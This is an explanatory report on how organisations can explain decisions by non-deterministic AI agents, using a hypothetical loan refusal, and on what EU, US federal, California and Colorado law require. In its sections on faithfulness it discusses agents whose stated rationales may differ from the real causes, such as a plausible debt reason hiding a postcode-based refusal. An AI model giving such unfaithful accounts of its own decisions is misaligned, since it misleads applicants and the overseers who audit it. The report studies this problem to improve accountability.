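# Explaining the decisions of non-deterministic AI agents under transparency laws: explanations made afterwards and rationales given with the decision

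## AI agents, varying runs and two ways of explaining a decision

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, plans steps, calls other programs and works towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. Organisations have begun to let agents make decisions about people, and transparency laws require these organisations to keep records of the decisions and explain them to the people affected. This is harder with agents because the same agent can take different steps, and reach a different decision, when it receives the same case twice. Someone can construct an explanation after the decision, or the agent can write out reasons while it decides, but in either case the stated reasons may not be the true ones.

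The definition above follows common usage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise defines an agent by its ability to make plans, adapt over several steps and interact with its environment. To do this, a model needs tools, such as a database search or an email account, and code that connects it to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding". *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names banking, insurance, health care and government as sectors where agents are actively deployed and transparency requirements are strict.

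### One run, step by step

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one case. In a hypothetical example, an applicant asks a lender for a personal loan, and the lender leaves the decision to an agent. This lender delegates more to AI than the banks in PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), which let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos.

The scaffolding first gives the model the lender's instructions, the lending rules and the applicant's file as text. The model then writes a plan to look up the credit record, add up the existing debts and check the employment history. This plan is often part of a chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer or action. Next, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a credit search with the applicant's name and date of birth.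 The scaffolding executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then calls another tool or writes its decision, in this case a refusal. The agent enters the refusal in the lender's system and sends the applicant a letter that gives too much existing debt as the reason.

A run leaves a trace, provided that somebody has arranged to record it. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments, followed by a final reply. Anyone who has to explain a decision needs more than that, so "trace" here means the recorded sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. The results matter because each one feeds the next step. Raza and colleagues write this as a pair of rules:

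aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ), and then sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Here sₜ is the state at step t, meaning all the information the agent has at that point. The agent samples its next action aₜ according to the probabilities π assigns to the possible actions, observes the result oₜ, and adds both to the state before choosing again. A small difference at an early step can therefore lead to a different final decision.

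Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that this changes what an explanation has to cover. Established methods treat a decision as the output of a fixed function, y = f(x), and ask which parts of the input x mattered most. An explanation of an agent's decision has to cover the whole trajectory, including why the agent chose a tool, dropped a strategy or carried a wrong value forward. Suppose the credit search returned a debt the applicant had paid off the year before. The model might then have reasoned correctly from a false figure. An explanation that only weighed the items in the applicant's original file would miss the error, because the false figure entered halfway through the run.

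### The same case, a different run

An AI agent is non-deterministic if the same case can produce different steps or a different decision in different runs. Yagubyan measured this variation by having six models, all released by mid-2025, carry out 19 office tasks ten times each (1,140 runs in total), with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, but varied more in the arguments they supplied. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word, though two letters can differ in wording and still give the same reason. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate variation in the outcome, which matters more to an applicant, from variation in the path. An agent may refuse the same loan application in every run but take different steps to reach that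 decision, which still makes it harder to audit. Across the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so there is little reason to expect better models alone to remove the problem.

### Explaining afterwards and explaining at the time

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the timing of an explanation by comparing the time of the event, t_X, with the time of its explanation, t_E. An explanation can come before the event (t_E < t_X), at the same time (t_E = t_X) or after it (t_E > t_X). A lender that publishes its lending criteria explains its decisions in advance, but only in general terms. A particular decision can be explained only when it is made or afterwards.

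A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a person or program constructs afterwards. For example, an analyst can read the trace, change an item in the file and run the agent again to see whether the decision changes, or ask the agent why it made the decision. A real-time rationale is a human-readable statement of reasons that the agent produces in the same run as the decision, and that the organisation delivers or stores with it. It can draw only on what was available to the model during that run. The sentence about debt in the refusal letter is a real-time rationale. If the applicant complains and an employee of the lender studies the trace and writes a fuller answer three weeks later, that answer is a post-hoc explanation, even if it quotes the agent's own words.

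The term "real-time" is slightly loose, because a model can write "refuse" and then give its reasons, all within a few seconds. A real-time rationale comes from the same run as the decision, even if it follows the decision in the text. Post-hoc methods that execute a non-deterministic agent again examine new runs, and have to infer from these what happened in the original one. However, running the agent again makes it possible to test a claim by experiment, which a rationale alone does not.

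Post-hoc explanations, which are made after a decision, have a poor reputation, partly because the name recalls "post-hoc rationalisation", the invention of a respectable reason for something done on other grounds. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends them on philosophical grounds, arguing that an explanation can simplify without being false. A driver who says that the engine died because they forgot the clutch pedal leaves out nearly all the mechanics but still gives a genuine explanation. On this view, a good explanation identifies the change in the input that would have led to the desired outcome, and an omission does harm only when it points to the wrong change. The defence is persuasive for a system that always gives the same answer to the same file. It needs amending for an AI agent, because a change in the input may only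 alter the odds of approval.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction on which most later work relies. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what drove the decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader. It can have either quality without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing makes them match what the other model did.

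The refusal letter is plausible because lenders do turn people down for having too much debt. But if the agent had responded to the applicant's postcode instead, paying off debts would not help the applicant get the loan, and the letter would conceal possible discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the accompanying explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. A faithful explanation, however, can sound absurd. If the word "temporary" on an old payslip led the agent to refuse the loan, a letter that said so would look like a mistake.

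Readers cannot close this gap by judging explanations carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not have needed one, so human approval measures plausibility. Language models make the problem worse because they are good at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes their tendency to favour plausibility to the way developers train them. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness, but these use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

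A rationale given during the run can be just as unfaithful as one assembled weeks later, because the model can make a decision on one basis and justify it on another within the same run. Chaduvula and colleagues describe reasoning traces as self-reported, and warn that they can diverge from the real causes of an agent's behaviour, especially when tool results or stored memories dominate the later steps. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier warned against trusting an explanation just because it is built into the model, and asked that built-in explanations pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. Researchers had, for example, treated a model's attention weights, which govern how much each word in the input contributes to a calculation, as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on that reading.

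They also argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes. In practice, an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its use, and how faithful that is may differ between debugging a system and explaining a refused loan.

### What was the reason for the refusal?

Suppose the applicant objects, and the lender runs the agent 20 more times on the unchanged file. The case and these figures are invented.

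| Result of the run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Refusal, citing existing debt | 9 |
| Refusal, citing a short job history | 5 |
| Approval | 6 |

In 20 runs, the agent refuses 14 times and approves 6 times. It had cited debt in the run that led to the letter, but it is unclear whether debt was the reason for the decision.

There is a good case for looking only at the run that led to the applicant being refused the loan, since the other twenty affected nobody. That run has its own trace, in which one can look for the debt figure and for what the model did with it. People already accept something similar from human officials, who give their own reasons and do not report what their colleagues would have decided.

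Yet the letter suggests that debt of this size leads to refusal, although six runs approved the loan with exactly the same debt. The file was identical in every run, so it cannot explain why one run refused the loan and another approved it. At most, it explains why refusal was more likely. This is a reason to describe the pattern, which is that on these facts the agent refuses about seven times in ten, usually citing debt and sometimes job history. Describing the pattern also gives applicants better advice, because someone who learns only about the debt may pay it off, apply again and be refused for a short job history.

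The pattern across runs can also miss what the applicant most needs to know. If the run that counted had picked up a false debt figure from the credit search and the repeat runs had not, the 20 results would not reveal the error. The counts also don't show what caused any of the refusals, since they record only the reasons the agent cited. The nine letters about debt and the five about job history might reflect two different assessments of the applicant, or one assessment that the model worded in two ways.

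Both descriptions can be true, because one covers what happened in one run and the other covers how the agent tends to decide when given this file. A letter that gives only "your debt was too high" as the reason explains that run, but leaves the reader to assume that the same reason explains the tendency, which in this case it does not.

### One decision, the whole system, and the record

The word "transparency" is used for three different demands. The applicant wants an explanation of one decision. A regulator, or a customer choosing between lenders, may want to know how the system works in general. An auditor wants records that let someone outside the lender check what happened. European law contains more than one kind of duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's data protection regulation as concerning a system's general logic,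 and Article 86 of the AI Act as concerning the main elements of a single decision.

Explaining single decisions, even many of them, is a poor way to explain a system. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a formal argument for this. An outsider starts with a set of decision rules that the system might be following. Seeing the decision on one case eliminates some of those rules, and an explanation of that case is informative only if it eliminates at least one more. Without strong assumptions about the system, common post-hoc methods eliminate no more. The paper conjectures that informative explanations are available for every case only where the decision rule is simple. In the lender's case, knowing that the agent rejected one application because of debt reveals almost nothing about how it treats a self-employed applicant with no debt.

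A general description of an agent also doesn't explain a particular decision. "Our system considers income, debts and employment" may be accurate, but it would fit every letter the lender sends, including approvals. Chaduvula and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. Summaries over many runs showed which kinds of behaviour went with success or failure, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given run.

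Records serve a separate purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes auditability, whether others can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, whether they can understand them. For auditability, it calls for tamper-resistant logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. Such a log might satisfy an auditor but be useless to the applicant, who would receive hundreds of lines of tool output instead of a reason. The opposite failure, in which the lender sends a clear letter but keeps no log, is harder to notice, and it leaves nobody able to check whether the agent looked up the debt in the run that refused the loan.

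## Finding out what European law requires

A lender in the European Union that uses an AI agent to refuse a loan may owe the applicant an explanation under two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations use personal data and has applied since May 2018. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The EU adopted both before agents that decide cases were common, so applying them to an agent that might have decided the same case differently takes some interpretation.

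### The right under the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan case that is the lender. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the preamble that explains the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

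Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, and Recital 71, which does, isn't binding by itself. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether any binding article created a right to an explanation. The best candidate was Article 15(1)(h), which entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, along with its significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked, when it collects the data from the person or obtains them from elsewhere. The lender usually hasn't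 made a decision at that stage, so it can only describe its system in general terms.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU ended the disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

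CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company that had produced the assessment, to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had already disclosed a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that CK could not work out from these disclosures how the score had come about, and ruled against the company.

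Dun & Bradstreet then supplied nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to establish what the company still had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK.

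The Vienna court wanted a way to check the explanation because the information CK received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that if nobody could compare an explanation with the decision it was supposed to explain, any controller could provide incorrect information. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

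### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The language versions of "meaningful information" variously suggest that the information should be useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the Court concluded that these meanings complement each other. Its main argument was that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough to let them contest it. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result.

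The Court did not adopt the expert's list. The controller must give a concise and intelligible explanation, so merely handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail. The person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the controller used them. The controller must explain this even when the system is complex.

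The judges gave one example of an explanation that might be enough, but did not require it. They suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

The Court also dealt with the conflict between the good score and the refusal. CK had a right to see the credit profile that the phone operator had relied on. If this profile differed from the disclosed score, the company had to explain the difference by showing how it had reached the actual result. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the Court requires a degree of faithfulness. "Equal weighting" may be a plausible account of a credit score, but it does not meet this requirement if the refusal rested on something else.

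### Trade secrets

The GDPR recognises trade secrets, but recital 63 states that they should not lead to a refusal of all information. Under the judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

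The lender's most likely secrets are its lending rules and its instructions to the model, and it could give both to a court. If it rents the model from another company, it may have less information to give about the model itself. The judgment does not discuss what happens when a controller lacks the information it is supposed to disclose.

### Applying the judgment to the refused loan

Dun & Bradstreet calculated its scores with a formula, and nobody suggested that the formula would produce a different score if run again on the same data. Applying the judgment to an agent that refuses the same file in 14 runs out of 20 therefore requires inference.

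The words "actually applied" seem to refer to the run that led to the refusal, because the lender never used the 20 repeat runs to decide anything. If the lender kept no trace of that run and based its explanation on a fresh one, its position would be much like that of Dun & Bradstreet, which disclosed one assessment when a different one had led to the refusal in that case. The two cases would be most alike if the fresh run ended in approval.

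The lender may also have to disclose how the outcome varies across runs. The Court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. Six approvals in 20 runs are a fact about how the mechanism works, and an applicant who knew about them could make a much stronger case for human review than one who had only read about the debt. Since the explanation exists to help people contest decisions, there is a good argument that a lender that knows about the variation should disclose it. The lender can point out that the judgment concerns the procedure applied to this applicant. But if a court accepted that argument, or limited the duty to variation the lender already knew about, lenders would have little reason to measure the variation.

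The trace alone would not be an adequate explanation, because it describes every step in detail, and the Court expressly found that kind of description insufficient. The lender still needs the trace to write an accurate short explanation, whether or not a separate logging duty applies.

A counterfactual explanation is harder to give for an agent than for a formula, where one can enter a lower debt and read off the new score. Suppose the lender halves the debt in the applicant's file, runs the agent another 20 times and gets 17 approvals (these figures are also invented). The lender can report that approvals rose from 6 in 20 to 17 in 20, but it cannot truthfully say that halving the debt would have changed the decision. The agent might have refused again, and it might have approved the loan with the original debt. Applicants would probably prefer a definite threshold, but any threshold would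 be false for this agent. A national court would have to decide whether a statement of odds is "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", the standard the Court of Justice used.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation in *Article 86*, and the European Commission publishes the current text on its AI Act Service Desk. An affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority, must provide these explanations, so the applicant can ask the lender for them even if another company built the agent.

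The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A lending agent is likely to qualify because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

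Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer considers the agent's recommendation and then signs the refusal, the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply, because the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, but the applicant could still have a right to one under Article 86.

Article 86 may add little for fully automated decisions, because its third paragraph limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's consumer groups, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, interprets the paragraph in the same way. On that interpretation, an applicant whom the agent refused by itself relies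 on the GDPR, and Article 86 matters mainly to people whose refusal involved a human. However, *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), a law journal article, treats the relationship between the two rights as unresolved, and even whether Article 86 applies to partly automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act concerns decisions already taken, and the Act places it in a section on remedies. A request under GDPR Article 15 for the reasons behind a refusal also comes after the decision. Neither provision requires the agent to write a rationale while it decides, so an accurate post-hoc explanation can satisfy both. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it has been clear that GDPR Article 15 covers the individual decision, as Article 86 does, and not only the system's general logic.

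### What Articles 13 and 50 require

Two other articles of the AI Act have the word "transparency" in their headings, but neither gives the applicant a right to reasons.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use that output appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The provider is whoever develops the system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The applicant benefits only indirectly, because a lender that cannot interpret its agent's output will struggle to explain a refusal. A lender that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it has no outside supplier to ask.

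Article 50 applies to AI systems whatever their risk class, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says this duty covers organisations that have developed a chatbot under their own brand. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the rest of Article 50 deals with synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. If the lender's agent chats with applicants, the lender has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI, which it can do in one sentence without giving any reason for a refusal.

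### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise those systems were behind schedule.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
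| AI Act, general date for provisions without their own | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, including Article 13, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same sections for systems classified as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

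The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The legislators did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the article, and the exceptions in Article 113 do not mention Article 86, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date in *Article 86*, and a law firm's client alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives it as the date for all remaining provisions that the omnibus did not postpone.

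Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. One can argue that the right in Article 86 applies already, because Annex III was not postponed and clearly lists credit scoring. One can also argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies in December 2027, so Article 86 covers nothing before then.

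The transitional rule in Article 111(2) gives some support to the later date. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's date of application, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Any credit agent in use today went into service before December 2027. Read literally, the rule exempts the lender from the whole Act for that agent, including Article 86, until somebody significantly changes the design. The rule makes an explicit exception for the prohibited practices in Article 5, but for no other provision that would help the applicant.

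This reading is also an inference, and it may be too broad. It would release the same lender from telling applicants that they are chatting with an AI, although Article 50 is meant to apply regardless of risk class. In recital 39, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain the grace period mainly as extra time for providers and don't mention people who want an explanation. If the exemption does cover Article 86, it could still end sooner for an agent than for an older scoring system, because a lender that replaces the agent's underlying model or adds new tools after December 2027 might be making a significant change.

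No authoritative reading seems to exist. Recital 40 of the omnibus explains the postponement without mentioning Article 86, and the Commission's page on the article gives no date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a detailed account of the new dates, does not discuss the problem either. The GDPR already requires the lender to explain a fully automated refusal, so the uncertainty matters most to applicants whose refusal a loan officer approved, and a cautious lender would give them an explanation too.

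### Explanations without a request

Both rights, as written, are most useful to people who know they can ask for an explanation. BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 under which deployers of high-risk systems would explain every automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, without waiting for a request. Under BEUC's proposal, a deployer that refuses a consumer's request because it believes it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. The consumer could then take the explanation to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, and lodge a complaint under Article 85. This would only be possible where governments have set up these authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that several had not yet done so.

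BEUC also argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case applies to Article 86. It points out that both Article 86 and the GDPR use the word "meaningful", but this is weak evidence because Article 86 refers to the "main elements" of a decision, while the GDPR refers to the "logic involved". BEUC's argument from purpose is stronger, because the Court worked out what an explanation must contain by asking what the person needs it for, and one can ask the same about Article 86.

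BEUC also wants explanations to let consumers detect breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight. An applicant would find this useful, but it is hard to see how the "main elements" of a decision to refuse a loan include the way a provider validated its software.

These are proposals for guidelines, and deployers have no duty to follow them. If the Commission adopted them, they would probably change how lenders produce explanations. An analyst can study the trace when one applicant complains, but not for each of thousands of refusals a month. A lender refusing that many people would probably have the agent write a real-time rationale for every refusal, and would then need a way to check whether those rationales were faithful.

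### The proposed change to GDPR Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also relax the test for decisions necessary for a contract. A lender could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a loan officer could have made the same decision.

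The rewrite met resistance among the member states. By March 2026, a draft compromise in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council announced that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published the next day, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. White adds that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text.

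Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. Even the Commission's version would mainly affect when a lender may leave the decision to an agent. The duty to explain comes from Article 15(1)(h). The Court based its interpretation of that duty on the applicant's right to contest the decision, so the Court's reasoning should hold as long as that right exists.

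## Finding out what United States and Canadian law requires

American lenders had to give refused applicants reasons long before AI agents existed. Amendments in 1976 added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must fulfil it. A lender must notify every applicant it refuses, without waiting for a request, and either give the reasons or say that the applicant has a right to them.

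### The adverse action notice

The duty applies whenever a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account and declining to raise a credit limit. It applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the European arguments about human involvement don't arise.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Under its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has 30 days to give the notice once it has all the information it normally considers. An agent may decide within minutes, which leaves most of that time for an employee to read the trace and check the reasons.

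The notice must give the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just refer to its internal standards or to a score that was too low. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, no specific number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help. A lawful notice can therefore be much less detailed than the explanation the Court of Justice of the EU required for CK.

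The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. By the same logic, if a lender's agent refused a loan because of the word "temporary" on an old payslip, the lender would have to disclose that reason and could not substitute a more respectable one. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, but if the real reason isn't listed, the lender can't just tick the closest one.

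CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) traces these rules to two purposes that courts and Congress have given for the notice. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit standing or correct a mistake. A notice serves neither purpose if it lists reasons that played no part in the decision. For instance, an applicant whose file contained a false debt figure would have no reason to look for it if the notice cited job history instead.

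The commentary treats credit scoring systems and judgmental systems differently. For credit scoring, it suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' averages and reporting the largest shortfalls. An agent that reads a file and writes "refuse" awards no points, so this method cannot be used. For a judgmental system, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. Regulation B defines a judgmental system as anything other than a statistically sound credit scoring system. An agent is therefore probably a judgmental system, although whoever wrote the comment was plainly thinking of a human.

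Many lenders would combine a scoring formula with an agent's assessment. If an applicant passes the formula but the agent then refuses them, the reasons must come from the agent's assessment. If the lending rules in the agent's instructions require refusal above a certain level of debt, the lender must disclose that factor.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's 2022 document was a circular, a statement of how the bureau reads the law. In it, the bureau concluded that lenders could not lawfully use algorithms for credit decisions if the algorithms were too complex to yield accurate reasons. The bureau warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation. A second circular, from 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

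The CFPB withdrew both circulars with effect from 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it now issued guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's summary of CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of anything it withdrew.

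The duty remains, because the 2022 circular took its main points from the statute, Regulation B and the commentary. Lenders are no longer told explicitly that failing to understand their own system is no defence. A lender could now try that defence, but it would still have to describe the actual factors accurately, and that requirement has no exception for complicated technology. The practical change may be in enforcement, because the bureau said in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, and that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

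### California

California has added rules on automated decision-making technology to its consumer privacy law. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply to businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, and to smaller ones that process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

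The rules cover only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who signs whatever the agent recommends would not count as involved.

Before using such a system, the business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the output, what part any human plays, and how the business would decide if they opted out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information, including its "parameters" and the specific output, and how the business used that output. It is unclear what "parameters" would mean for a language model, since an applicant could learn nothing from its billions of internal numbers. "Specific output" is clearer, and seems to mean the output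 of the run that decided the case. The business must also offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, for instance in hiring. California's privacy law already contains a right of correction, though these rules don't include one.

California's rules count lending as a significant decision, but they may do little for a refused borrower. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and that exemption would normally cover a consumer's loan application. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers various data sets that California's rules exempt. California's rules are likely to matter more to people refused a job or a flat by an AI agent.

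### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January as the start date.

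The Colorado law covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision about lending, employment, housing or certain other services. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. An agent that recommends refusal to a loan officer is therefore likely to be covered, while one that only summarises the file is not. The state's Department of Law, which writes the detailed rules, proposed in October to presume material influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same result independently. A reviewer may indeed do so, but the draft let lenders rebut the presumption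 by showing that the review was independent. Without a presumption, a lender could nearly always claim that its loan officer would have refused anyway.

The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system in Colorado, must give notice before using it. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, such as the system's version and the sources of the personal data.

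The Colorado statute does not expressly require reasons. The first draft of the rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would have required deployers to state the principal reasons specifically and identify any inferences behind them. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach, which is close to the position the CFPB had taken in its withdrawn circular. The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the final rules extend to loan servicing. Only the adopted wording is binding, so the August draft is evidence only of what the department wanted.

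After an adverse decision, people can have false data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, must not simply default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. A lender therefore needs to know the agent's reasons when it conducts a review, even if it never had to put them in a letter. The system's supplier must give the lender the information it needs for its disclosures, and the August draft suggested that this include instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output.

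For three years, deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance. The statute lists version identifiers and changelogs as examples of these records but does not mention traces. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected.

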